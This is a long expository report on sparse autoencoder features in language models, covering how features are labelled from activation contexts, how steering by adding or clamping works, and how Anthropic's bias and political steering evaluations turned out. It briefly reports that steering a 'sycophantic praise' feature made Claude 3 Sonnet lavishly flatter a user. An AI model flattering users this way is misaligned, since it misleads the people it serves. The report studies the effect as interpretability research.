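# Predicting what a steered feature does from the contexts where it fires

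## Features, the contexts where they fire, and steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a short list of active units, called features, from a dictionary that may hold millions. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is most active, so one that responds to passages about the immune system becomes "the immunology feature". Steering means changing a feature's value while the model runs to change what the model writes. Someone who turns up the immunology feature expects the model to write more about immunology.

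That expectation is an inference from where a feature fires to what it does, and it can fail at several points. Identifying them requires knowing what a feature consists of and exactly what steering changes.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. While it runs it keeps one long vector of numbers at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream. A layer consists of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position on its own. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write the process as two additions, leaving out normalisation:

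h_mid = h_pre + R_A(h_pre)

h_post = h_mid + R_M(h_mid)

Here h_pre is the vector that arrives at the layer, R_A and R_M are the updates that the attention and MLP blocks compute, and h_post is the vector that goes on to the next layer. The blocks only add to the stream, so a vector added at layer 10 remains a term in the sum at the last layer, although a later block may add something that cancels it. The model multiplies the final stream by its unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits, the raw scores that it converts to probabilities.

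Individual numbers in the stream mean little by themselves. A model represents more concepts than the stream has dimensions, and is usually thought to store them as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

### Encoder and decoder

An SAE works on the residual-stream vector x at one layer and one token position. In the notation that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) use in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, it computes:

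a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The upper line is the encoder, which determines when each feature is active and how strongly. Each feature i has its own row of W_enc. The SAE takes the dot product of that row with x, adds a bias, and applies σ, a function that sets negative values (in some designs, everything below a learned threshold) to zero. The result is the feature's activation a_i, which is zero for most features on most tokens. The lower line is the decoder, which determines what a feature contributes when it is active. Each feature has its own column of W_dec, called its decoder direction d_i, and adds a_i times d_i to x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x.

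In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, and the rest was reconstruction error. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

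Training an SAE minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on feature activity that keeps the number of active features small. Neither term depends on the text the language model then generates, so an SAE could reach a very low loss with a dictionary full of directions that have no effect on the later layers.

A feature needs separate weights for detecting a direction and for writing it because the directions in the dictionary overlap. If they were all perpendicular to each other, one vector could do both. With overlap, a detector that copied its own direction would also respond whenever a neighbouring feature was present, so the encoder row works better if it tilts away from the neighbours. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of SAEs trained on text embeddings, found a mean cosine similarity of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and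 decoder vectors, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. Features with close neighbours tended to have larger gaps between the two vectors.

The gap can be small. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found that encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned in the public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They still define a feature as the pair of vectors, arguing that reading from the stream and writing into it are different operations and that either one may be interpretable without the other.

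### Activation contexts and labels

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, pass the residual stream at every token through the encoder, and record a_i. The texts and token positions with the highest values of a_i are the feature's top activation contexts.

Templeton and colleagues drew their contexts from the Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections of text. For each feature, they displayed snippets from the 20 texts that activated it most, with each token coloured by how strongly the feature fired on it. They also sampled at random from evenly spaced bands between zero and the feature's maximum activation. This helps because the strongest examples can be more uniform than the rest. For example, their Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other bridges and monuments. Arad and colleagues took contexts from Neuronpedia,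 a public website for browsing features, requiring at least 20 sentences per feature and using at most 100.

A label is a short description of what the contexts have in common. Usually another language model writes it after reading the strongest examples.

Templeton and colleagues searched collections that contained none of the dialogue between a human and an assistant on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model, and they warn that features concerned with such dialogue may show up poorly in the examples. Their steering experiments, however, used prompts in exactly that dialogue format, so the contexts and the steering effects came from different kinds of text.

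### The logit lens

Contexts describe the input side of a feature. The cheapest look at its output side is the logit lens, which takes a vector from the middle of the network and treats it as if it were the final one. Arad and colleagues give the formula

ℓ(x) = W_unembedᵀ LN(x)

where LN is the model's last normalisation step and W_unembed is the unembedding matrix. The answer is one score per vocabulary token. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the method to SAE features by putting the decoder direction d_i in the place of x. The tokens with the highest scores are then the ones that d_i would favour if it travelled straight to the output. No corpus is necessary, and no prompt.

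But a vector in the residual stream does not only travel straight to the output. Every later block also reads the stream, and its update changes when the stream changes. Lee and colleagues separate the direct effect of a feature from these indirect effects by asking how much the logits y move for a small change in a_i:

∂y/∂a_i = Uᵀ [ ∏ (I + J_M)(I + J_A) ] d_i

U is again the unembedding matrix. I is the identity, which passes the vector along unchanged, and J_A and J_M describe how the output of an attention or MLP block responds to a small change in its input. The product runs over all the layers above the SAE. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route the change can take. With ten layers above the SAE, there are twenty brackets and 2²⁰ routes, a little over a million. The logit lens keeps only the route that bypasses every block.

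Counting routes exaggerates the problem, since many of them may contribute almost nothing. Still, for many features, especially in early layers, the logit lens returns a list of tokens with no recognisable theme, and Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing routes. Their own formula holds only for small changes around one particular input, because the J terms depend on the text the model is processing, and steering rarely makes small changes.

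### Adding and clamping

Researchers steer in two main ways.

The simpler steering method adds a fixed vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, rescale the feature's decoder direction to length one, multiply it by a coefficient c, and add the result to the residual stream at the SAE's layer. They do this at every token position, including the prompt, the formatting tokens around it, and each new token the model generates. Whether c is large depends on the length of the residual-stream vectors before steering. At the layers they steered, the average length was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and they varied c up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A coefficient of 10 is about 29 per cent of the average length in the Llama model but only about 0.6 per cent in the Qwen model.

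The other way, clamping, sets the feature's activation to a chosen number α. Templeton and colleagues encode x, decode it to get x̂, and save the reconstruction error, x − x̂. They then replace the feature's activation with α and leave all other activations unchanged. Finally, they decode the edited list, add the error back, and run the remaining layers on the result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use the same method in *Steering LLMs?*. Both teams apply it at every token position, and Jørgensen and Hansen include the special token that marks the beginning of a text.

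Because the decoder is linear, most of this procedure cancels out. The vector that continues through the model is

x + (α − a_i) d_i

so clamping is also an addition, of an amount that varies with how active the feature already was. Adding gives every position the same push. Clamping brings every position to the same value, with a large push where the feature was silent and a small or even negative one where it was already strong. On a prompt that has nothing to do with the feature, a_i is zero and the two methods coincide, provided that c and α stand for the same length. Clamping to zero is ablation: it removes whatever the feature was contributing. Clamping to a negative number is possible as well, although the encoder never produces one.

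Published steering methods differ in smaller ways. Arad and colleagues take the largest activation that any feature reached on the prompt and add a multiple of it to the steered feature's activation. As they write the method, they then pass on the decoder's output without adding back the reconstruction error. The later layers therefore receive a steered approximation of x, and some of the change in the output may come from the approximation rather than the steering.

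None of these methods reproduces what happens when a feature fires without intervention. A feature that might be active on only a handful of tokens in ordinary text is active on every token under steering, including commas and formatting marks. Templeton and colleagues also found that interesting results typically required clamping a feature outside the range they had observed on their data. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They suspect that high values are necessary because steering changes only one feature, while in real text several related features would rise together.

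### A worked example

Suppose a model has a three-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens: "tea", "road" and "bridge". The numbers are invented, and the model has no normalisation. The unembedding columns are (1, 0, 0) for "tea", (0, 1, 0) for "road" and (0, 0.5, 1) for "bridge". At the last position of a prompt, the stream is x = (2, 1, 0). Its dot products with these columns are the logits 2, 1 and 0.5, so "tea" is the most likely next token.

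Suppose a feature is inactive on this prompt and has the unit-length decoder direction d = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The logit lens on d gives 0 for "tea", 0.6 for "road" and 1.1 for "bridge", so it predicts "bridge". Steering with c = 5 adds 5d = (0, 3, 4), and the stream becomes (2, 4, 4). If this is the last layer, the prediction is correct.

Another MLP unit now sits between the steered layer and the output. If the third number in the stream exceeds 1, the unit adds twice the excess to the first number. It adds nothing on the unsteered prompt, but on the steered prompt the excess is 3, so it adds 6.

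| | Stream at the output | "tea" | "road" | "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | (2, 1, 0) | 2 (63%) | 1 (23%) | 0.5 (14%) |
| 5d added, no later unit | (2, 4, 4) | 2 (2%) | 4 (12%) | 6 (87%) |
| 5d added, later unit present | (8, 4, 4) | 8 (87%) | 4 (2%) | 6 (12%) |

With the extra unit in place, steering towards "bridge" makes the model assign a higher probability to "tea" than before. The feature's decoder direction and its logit-lens list are the same in both steered rows, as are its activation contexts, which depend only on the layers below.

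Clamping this feature to 5 would have had the same effect as adding 5d, because the feature was inactive on this prompt. The two methods differ when the feature is already active. If its activation were 3, adding 5d would raise its contribution from 3d to 8d, while clamping it to 5 would raise it only to 5d.

### From contexts to effects

This report examines the inference that if a feature fires on X, amplifying it will make the model produce X. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe this inference as the foundation of the standard way of interpreting features, in which researchers label a feature from its top contexts and then confirm the label by steering that one feature at a typical strength. Templeton and colleagues distinguish two claims, which need separate evidence: that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour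 in a relevant way.

The best reason to expect this inference to hold is how the language model's later layers were trained. Whenever X appeared in its training text, the residual stream at this layer contained a component along something close to d_i. Training adjusted the later layers to predict the next token from such vectors. If the component carried useful information about X, the later layers should have learned to treat it as a sign that X is present, and text about X mostly goes on being about X. Adding d_i to an unrelated prompt gives the later layers part of what they would have received if the prompt had been about X, so they should make text about X more likely.

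I take this to be a good argument. It has two premises that can fail, however.

One is that later layers use the component. A direction can be present in the stream whenever X is present and still not affect anything downstream. Because the stream is a sum, what an early layer wrote for the next few layers to use may remain there afterwards. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge in their notes on method that, in principle, "a feature could consistently respond to something, and then have no function".

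The other premise is that X is followed by more X. This is roughly true for topics, which may be why they make such good demonstrations, but it is often false elsewhere. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on errors in computer code, such as misspelled variables, divisions by zero and invalid inputs. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to a high value on a program without bugs, the model wrote an error message rather than buggy code. A reader who predicted the effect directly from the feature's label would have been wrong. Error messages tend to follow bugs, so asking what usually comes next in the contexts would have given a better forecast than asking what the contexts are about.

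Steering a feature can change where the model attends, an effect that does not correspond to any topic or token. Liu and Deng trace how the next layer's attention block reads a decoder direction. Adding the direction at one position can change which earlier positions that position attends to, or how much attention it receives from later ones. Such a feature redirects information already in the prompt, so its effect on the output depends on what that information is.

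The weaker of the two objections is that activation contexts depend on the encoder, while steering uses the decoder. Overwriting a feature's decoder column with random numbers would leave its contexts, and therefore its label, unchanged. The objection is weaker because training ties the two vectors together, since the SAE can only reconstruct x if d_i resembles something x contains when the feature fires. Where the encoder and decoder point in almost the same direction, as in the Gemma 2 SAEs, the objection has little force.

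The remaining objection is that contexts show what makes a feature fire but not what the feature causes. Even a perfect match between encoder and decoder would only guarantee that steering inserts the same direction that the feature detects. We still would not know what later layers do with that direction. Liu and Deng raise the same objection, calling interpretation from contexts correlational because it cannot specify what changes in the computation when someone turns the feature up or off.

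Templeton and colleagues took two example prompts and compared how strongly each feature was active with how much the output changed when they ablated it. The correlation was 0.12. A gradient-based estimate of each feature's influence, which takes the later layers into account, correlated with the ablation effect at about 0.81. Two prompts in one model are limited evidence, and the comparison concerns the size of an effect, whereas the inference from contexts to steering concerns its content. Ablation also removes features that were active, while steering can amplify features that were silent. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that how strongly a feature fires is nearly the same as how much it matters to the output. In the abstract of a later edition of the paper, Templeton and colleagues write that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully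 capture what the model computes.

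## First tests: the Golden Gate Bridge feature and 29 features related to social bias

Templeton and colleagues used steering to test whether their interpretations of features also described the features' effects. They interpreted each feature only from the contexts where it fired, then amplified it on prompts where it had been inactive. An interpretation could fail this test, because nothing in the procedure guaranteed that the output would be related to it.

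In the examples chosen for presentation, steering a feature had the kind of effect that its contexts suggested. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its observed maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the bridge. Another feature fires on transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Clamping it to five times its maximum changed the model's advice on getting to a grocery store down the street. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, quote the answers as "Walk" without steering and "Walk across the bridge" with it.

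The "sycophantic praise" feature fires on flattery, such as praise of emperors. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to five times its maximum, the model wrote lavish praise of a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". The "gender bias awareness" feature fires on text about professions dominated by one sex, such as a remark that female nurses outnumber male nurses by about ten to one. When they clamped this feature on and asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", it favoured female pronouns and wrote that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession.

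In each case, a reader could predict the subject of the steered output from the contexts where the feature fires, but could predict its form less reliably. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on ordinary remarks about the bridge, such as someone hoping to reach it before sunset. A reader of those remarks would expect the steered model to mention the bridge, but probably not to claim to be the bridge.

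These features were also unusually good candidates because Templeton and colleagues selected their opening examples, including the bridge and transit features, for having straightforward interpretations. They warn that the examples do not represent the whole dictionary. They found features mainly by giving the model a phrase and looking at which features fired most strongly on it. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were the Golden Gate Bridge feature, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for the names of landmarks. Steering each of these five would have been a good test of whether features that fire in similar contexts have similar effects, since they all fire on the same word in the same phrase, but Templeton and colleagues describe a steering result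 only for the first.

They also had some freedom in choosing prompts and strengths. The strength needed for an interesting result varied from feature to feature. In one of their code demonstrations, the model rewrote a buggy program correctly, but only after they added a command-line marker to the end of the prompt. They do not report how many features they steered without success. The demonstrations show that contexts can predict the effect of steering, but not how often they do.

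### A test with numbers

Five months later, in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and fifteen colleagues tested steering on the same model with benchmarks instead of single prompts. They wanted to find out, among other things, whether the contexts where a feature fires are enough to predict its effects. Five of the sixteen had also worked on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so this was a follow-up rather than an independent check.

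Durmus and colleagues (2024) took 29 features from the largest of the earlier SAEs and list them all in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. Most concern gender, age, discrimination, disability, political ideology, neutrality or balance. Two concern specific political issues, with one firing on the pro-life position on abortion and the other on the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers. A few are less obvious, such as agreement, refusal and Asian food.

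The team steered by adding an amount they call the steering factor, which they varied over nine values from −20 to 20. They describe this range as arbitrary. For details they refer to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which used the feature's observed maximum as the unit. If they kept that unit, a factor of 5 means adding five times the maximum.

They ran five evaluations. Two measured general ability: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, measured nine kinds of social bias. The other two used multiple-choice questions that a language model had written about abortion and immigration. For each question, they drew ten answers from the steered model and used the proportion of each answer to estimate its probability.

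In the earlier demonstrations, Templeton and colleagues looked for an effect where the label led them to expect one. Durmus and colleagues ran every feature on every evaluation, so they could also find effects that nobody expected.

### Factors between −5 and 5

MMLU accuracy was highest for steering factors between −5 and 5, a range the team calls the "sweet spot", and fell more steeply outside it. The team was surprised that the same range held for all 29 features. Results on PubMedQA were similar.

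The appendix illustrates this with responses to the sentence about the nurse, steered with the gender bias awareness feature. At factor 0, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it completed the sentence with "she" and added that nursing is historically a female-dominated field, though there are also many male nurses. At 12, instead of completing the sentence, it greeted the user and talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching. This answer was useless, though its subject was still what the feature's contexts would suggest.

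The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum, which is outside this range if both studies use the same units. In that case, the most famous example of a feature doing what its contexts suggest would come from a strength at which the model's general abilities had probably begun to decline.

Ronge and colleagues object that the range shows only where steering does no damage, since a feature that barely affects the model would also leave its MMLU score intact. They are right about the benchmark, and the objection may well apply to some of the 29 features, but not to all of them, because several changed the model's answers on other evaluations by large amounts within the same range.

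### Gender bias, age bias and neutrality

A BBQ question presents a situation involving people from different social groups and asks which of them fits a description. The text contains the answer in the disambiguated version but not in the ambiguous version, where the correct choice is "unknown". The bias score measures how far the model's choices lean towards the stereotype.

As the factor for the gender bias awareness feature rose from −5 to 5, the gender bias score increased by 10%. The age bias score increased by 13%, even though the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age. Durmus and colleagues count the first result as on-target and the second as off-target. (On the political questions they describe a fall from 25% to near zero as a fall "by 25%", so their percentages are percentage points there, and presumably here too.)

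Both changes are differences between strong suppression and strong amplification. Someone who only turned the feature up, from 0 to 5, would see just part of each change.

Steering the "gender bias awareness" feature increased measured gender bias, although someone who had only the label might expect a model more aware of bias to give less biased answers. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the steered model overemphasises gender bias in its responses, which the evaluation scores as bias. They add that their automatic labels capture the topic of a feature's contexts but "do not necessarily indicate the directionality of a given feature".

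The contexts where the feature fires are a better guide to its effect than its label. They are largely statements about how many women or men work in a profession. People often use such statements to infer something about an individual from the group, as in the passage about a dental hygienist, where the writer might choose "she" because over 90% of hygienists are women. A model that reasons this way will pick the stereotypical person when the correct answer is "unknown". It could do the same with old and young people, which would explain the rise in age bias. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the overall BBQ bias score, which also rose with this feature.

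Two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", worked more as hoped. Amplifying either one tended to lower the bias score in all nine BBQ categories, most of all for age, disability status and physical appearance. Raising the steering factor from 0 to 5 for the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17 points, disability bias by 7 and the overall bias score by about 3. This feature barely changed BBQ accuracy, while the neutrality feature reduced it slightly.

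It is less clear that the model became less inclined to stereotype. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that the BBQ score for ambiguous questions is a product:

ambiguous bias score = c × (2p − 1)

Here c is the proportion of questions on which the model picks a person rather than "unknown", and p is the proportion of those picks that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model picks someone on 40% of the questions and three quarters of its picks fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If steering makes it pick someone on only 20% of the questions and answer "unknown" on the rest, the score drops to 0.1, although its preference between the two people has not changed.

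Li and colleagues found something similar when they steered Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with a direction derived from pairs of stereotypical and non-stereotypical answers. On the age questions, the model picked a person on 65% of ambiguous items, down from 98%, and the ambiguous bias score fell from 0.344 to 0.101. The score for disambiguated questions, which leaves out "unknown" answers, rose slightly, from 0.007 to 0.027. They found nearly the reverse in Llama-3.2-3B, where the ambiguous score did not change and the disambiguated score fell in all six categories they tested.

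Durmus and colleagues do not say which of the two scores they used, and their method was different, so their neutrality result could be of either kind. If their accuracy figure covers both versions of the questions, more "unknown" answers would raise accuracy on the ambiguous half and lower it on the other, which could leave overall accuracy about the same. Separate accuracy figures for the two halves would resolve this.

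The difference is small for predicting the effects of steering, however, because a model that declines to choose between two people when it lacks the evidence is behaving neutrally. The contexts predicted the effects well on either reading, which remains the most encouraging result in the study.

### Abortion and immigration

The political questions produced the largest effects. The table gives the percentage-point changes in the proportion of anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers, within the steering range from −5 to 5, that Durmus and colleagues report in their text. A dash means the text gives no figure.

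| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |
| Discrimination awareness | – | −25 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | – | 3.9 (direction not stated) |

Much of this table matches what someone would have guessed from reading the contexts where the features fire. Amplifying the pro-life feature made the model choose anti-abortion answers far more often, and amplifying the left-wing feature had the opposite effect. Amplifying the neutrality feature raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the team interprets as neutrality on the issue.

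Durmus and colleagues stress that the pro-life feature had a much larger effect on immigration answers than the feature explicitly about immigrants. They note that the pro-life feature does not appear to fire on text about immigration. In a figure caption, they call its effect on immigration answers the largest of all, but by their numbers the left-wing, discrimination and political neutrality features each had a larger effect.

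It is surprising both that a feature about abortion affected answers about immigration and that a feature about immigration hardly did. The second result is the more serious problem for predicting effects from contexts, because the feature hardly affected answers on its own subject. Anyone familiar with American politics could have guessed that the pro-life feature might also affect answers about immigration, since opinions on the two issues tend to go together.

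The label may help to explain the miss. It describes the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers, which people mention both to endorse it and to refute it. If the feature represents the idea without a position on it, amplifying it need not make the model agree. By contrast, the label of the pro-life feature describes a position. But the label alone isn't a reliable guide to whether the model will express an opinion. The left-wing feature is labeled as firing on "mentions" of left-wing politics, which also covers attacks on it, yet amplifying it made the model answer like a left-winger.

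The evaluation may also be part of the problem. Turning up an immigration feature might make the model write a lot about immigrants and jobs, as turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made it write about the bridge. A multiple-choice answer cannot show this because it records only which side the model takes. The contexts where the feature fires may never have indicated which side that would be.

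### How far the numbers can be trusted

Durmus and colleagues see "some evidence" that one cannot always predict a feature's effects from the contexts where it fires. Later in the post they put it more strongly, describing a disconnect between those contexts and the resulting behaviour. They list several weaknesses of their study, some more important than others.

Sampling noise matters least for the political results. Durmus and colleagues took only ten samples per question, and they attribute visible fluctuations in their plots to this, but each percentage combines the answers to many questions. Every figure in the appendix's tables on political prompts is a multiple of 0.05, which would fit 2,000 answers per figure, or 200 questions with ten samples each. Durmus and colleagues do not state these numbers. If they are right, and the steering runs used the same questions, the standard error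 of a difference between two settings is at most about 1.6 percentage points. The shifts of 50 and 21.6 points are then far too large to be noise, while the immigration feature's shift of 3.9 points is small but perhaps not zero. The BBQ results are harder to judge without the number of questions in each category.

Selection is a bigger problem. With 29 features, nine BBQ categories and two political topics, there were 319 combinations of feature and topic, and the post discusses about a dozen in detail. Among so many, some striking off-target effects would be likely to turn up even if most features behaved as expected. Durmus and colleagues plot results for many more features in the appendix, but they do not count how many effects were on-target, off-target or absent. Their study therefore gives no rate of successful predictions, and neither do the demonstrations it was meant to improve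 on. The 29 features are also a tiny part of the dictionary, and the team picked them for their connection to bias and politics, where concepts are unusually entangled. Features for chemical elements or programming syntax might be more predictable.

No one recorded a prediction in advance, either. "Unexpected" in the post means unexpected to the people who ran the experiment. In a stricter test, several readers would have used the contexts to forecast the change on each evaluation, and the experimenters would have compared those forecasts with the results.

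Durmus and colleagues steered the whole prompt, including the question, which may have caused some of the off-target effects. When the pro-life direction is added at every token of a question about immigration, the model may process the question as part of an argument about abortion. Its answer may then reflect that misreading rather than a changed stance on immigration. The team proposed steering only the response tokens, which would separate these two possibilities, but did not try it.

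They also do not report a comparison with a random direction of the same size, a control that Li and colleagues included. Without this control, it is difficult to separate the effects of this feature from the effects of disturbing the model at all. On the political questions, a disturbance could look like a change of opinion. If a model normally gives the anti-immigration answer a quarter of the time and steering makes it choose more or less at random between two options, the proportion rises to about half. This increase of about 25 points is close to what the pro-life and political neutrality features produced. Random choice cannot explain the effect of the left-wing feature, which reduced anti-immigration answers to nearly zero.

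### The same spread from prompts

The most useful evidence on where the spread comes from is at the end of the appendix, where Durmus and colleagues influenced the model with written instructions instead of features. They wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, each telling the model to hold a certain view, and then asked it both sets of political questions. The captions of the two tables with same-topic results appear to be swapped, so the figures below follow the tables' contents.

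| Instruction to the model | Anti-abortion answers (%) | Anti-immigration answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05 | 40.85 |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5 | 34.2 |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0 | 51.45 |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05 | 48.45 |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6 | 4.3 |
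| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65 | 24.2 |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.85 | 51.9 |
| Strongly against immigration | 51.0 | 55.2 |

Prompts about abortion changed the answers about immigration, and vice versa. Going from "generally for abortion rights" to "generally against abortion" raised anti-abortion answers by about 70 points and anti-immigration answers by about 35, half as much. With the two strongly worded abortion prompts, the ratio was 14%. For the immigration prompts, it was 47% with the "generally for" and "cautious" versions and 25% with the strong ones. The pro-life feature's effect on immigration answers was 43% of its effect on abortion answers, which is within the range that ordinary instructions produced.

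A plain English sentence about abortion also affects Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about immigration, even though the sentence contains no decoder direction that might include something about immigration. The spread is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the pro-life feature or to SAEs in general. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned to associate the two positions, so pushing it towards one also pushes it towards the other. Durmus and colleagues mention such correlations as a possible cause of the cross-topic effects.

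Work on other models supports the idea that political positions tend to go together. *Think Again!* (2025) reports correlations between language models' answers on different contested topics, and its classification puts immigration on an axis from progressive to conservative. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) finetuned models towards the political left or right, then asked them to choose between literal directions. Before this training, the model chose "right" over "left" 44.5% of the time. Left-wing training reduced this to between 36% and 38%, and right-wing training increased it to between 47% and 49%. Choices between east and west, which have no such political meaning, stayed at about 50%. Finetuning changes a model's weights and steering does not, so the comparison is loose. Still, if political finetuning can affect choices between left and right turns, it is hardly surprising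 that an effect on abortion would spread to immigration.

But association does not explain the whole table, because the most extreme prompts did not always have the most extreme effects on the other topic. The prompt strongly in favour of abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than the moderate version, 40.85% against 16.3%. The three least favourable immigration prompts all left anti-abortion answers at about 51%, whether the model was told to take a balanced view or to oppose immigration strongly. An instruction about one topic may sometimes make the model split its answers evenly on the other. The tables have no row for the model without an instruction, so it is hard to say how much of the spread comes from association and how much from this even splitting.

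Either way, the contexts where a feature fires would not reveal it. Trying a few prompts on the same subject would have been a better guide to the pro-life feature's side effects than reading any number of its top activating texts.

The prompt results also make it harder to blame the test questions for the immigration feature's failure. With different instructions about immigration, the share of anti-immigration answers varied between 4.3% and 55.2%, so the questions were clearly sensitive to the model's stance. Amplifying the feature as far as the team could without harming the model's general abilities moved that share by only 3.9 percentage points.

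### Later checks on other models

These results come from one layer of one model, released in March 2024, and a single set of SAEs. Neither the model nor the SAEs are public, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the experiment and have had to look for the same behaviour in other models.

Ronge and colleagues came closest to repeating the original demonstrations. They reproduced the basic result in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using public SAEs for each of its 32 layers. When they amplified a coffee feature from layer 18, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. A feature for regret and sadness turned cheerful openings into sorrowful ones, and one for phrases such as "would have" filled the output with hypothetical statements.

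Other features did not behave as their labels implied. One labelled "pigeons and airborne topics", which does fire on the words "Racing Pigeon", changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at three different strengths. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a low strength, and to tennis only when the researchers doubled that strength.

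The tennis case is weak evidence because Ronge and colleagues show one short completion per setting, with some randomness in the choice of words, and a very small push could switch the model from one popular sport to another. The pigeon case is stronger because the answer stayed the same as the strength rose. Like the two Anthropic teams, however, they present selected examples, and they acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern if steering is to be used where safety depends on it. That is fair, but it leaves open how common such failures are.

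Further studies tested parts of the 2024 findings with other models and benchmarks. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which covers Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, and *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) both report that steering can control the intended behaviour while making the model worse at other tasks. Arad and colleagues, who studied the link between contexts and effects more directly, found that what activates a feature is a poor predictor of whether it will steer well, and that its influence on the output is a better one.

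## How a label is written from contexts, and what it leaves out

A dictionary can have millions of features, too many for anyone to read the contexts of each one, so people who want to steer a model can search for a feature by its label instead. Their prediction of what steering will do then depends on the label, a sentence that a language model wrote after reading a few dozen snippets. The label omits some of what the snippets contained, and the scores used to identify bad labels often don't reflect these omissions.

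### From snippets to a sentence

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applying it to single neurons rather than SAE features. GPT-4 read texts on which a GPT-2 neuron fired and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

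Researchers ran ten million tokens of a public training corpus through Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and recorded when each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired, and listed the activation strengths after each snippet. A larger Llama model then described what the examples had in common, and this description became the feature's label. Labeling a million features this way costs about $200.

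The choice of corpus affects which features this method can label, because a feature that never fires on the corpus has no contexts. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% never fired on the sample, but only 1% never fired on text from the Pile.

### What the scores measure

To score a label, Bills and colleagues gave it to a language model along with some text and asked the model to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Paulo and colleagues use tests that need less computation. In "detection", the scorer reads the label and several snippets and picks out those on which it expects the feature to fire. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the snippets are marked, and the scorer judges whether the feature fires on the marked tokens.

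Labels assigned to features at random score about 51% on both the fuzzing and detection tests. Real labels had median scores of 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection. Labels that people wrote for 100 features scored almost the same, 75% and 74%, so a more careful writer would probably not help much.

A single label can do well on one test and badly on the other. One label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection because it identified the right kind of word but not the right kind of sentence. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) say in *FADE* that the field lacks standardised ways to evaluate labels. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) states in its subtitle that pipeline choices dominate the variance in autointerpretability scores.

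These scores compare a label only with a feature's activations, so they contain no information about the feature's effects. Deleting every layer above the SAE would leave the model unable to produce text, but it would not change any label's score.

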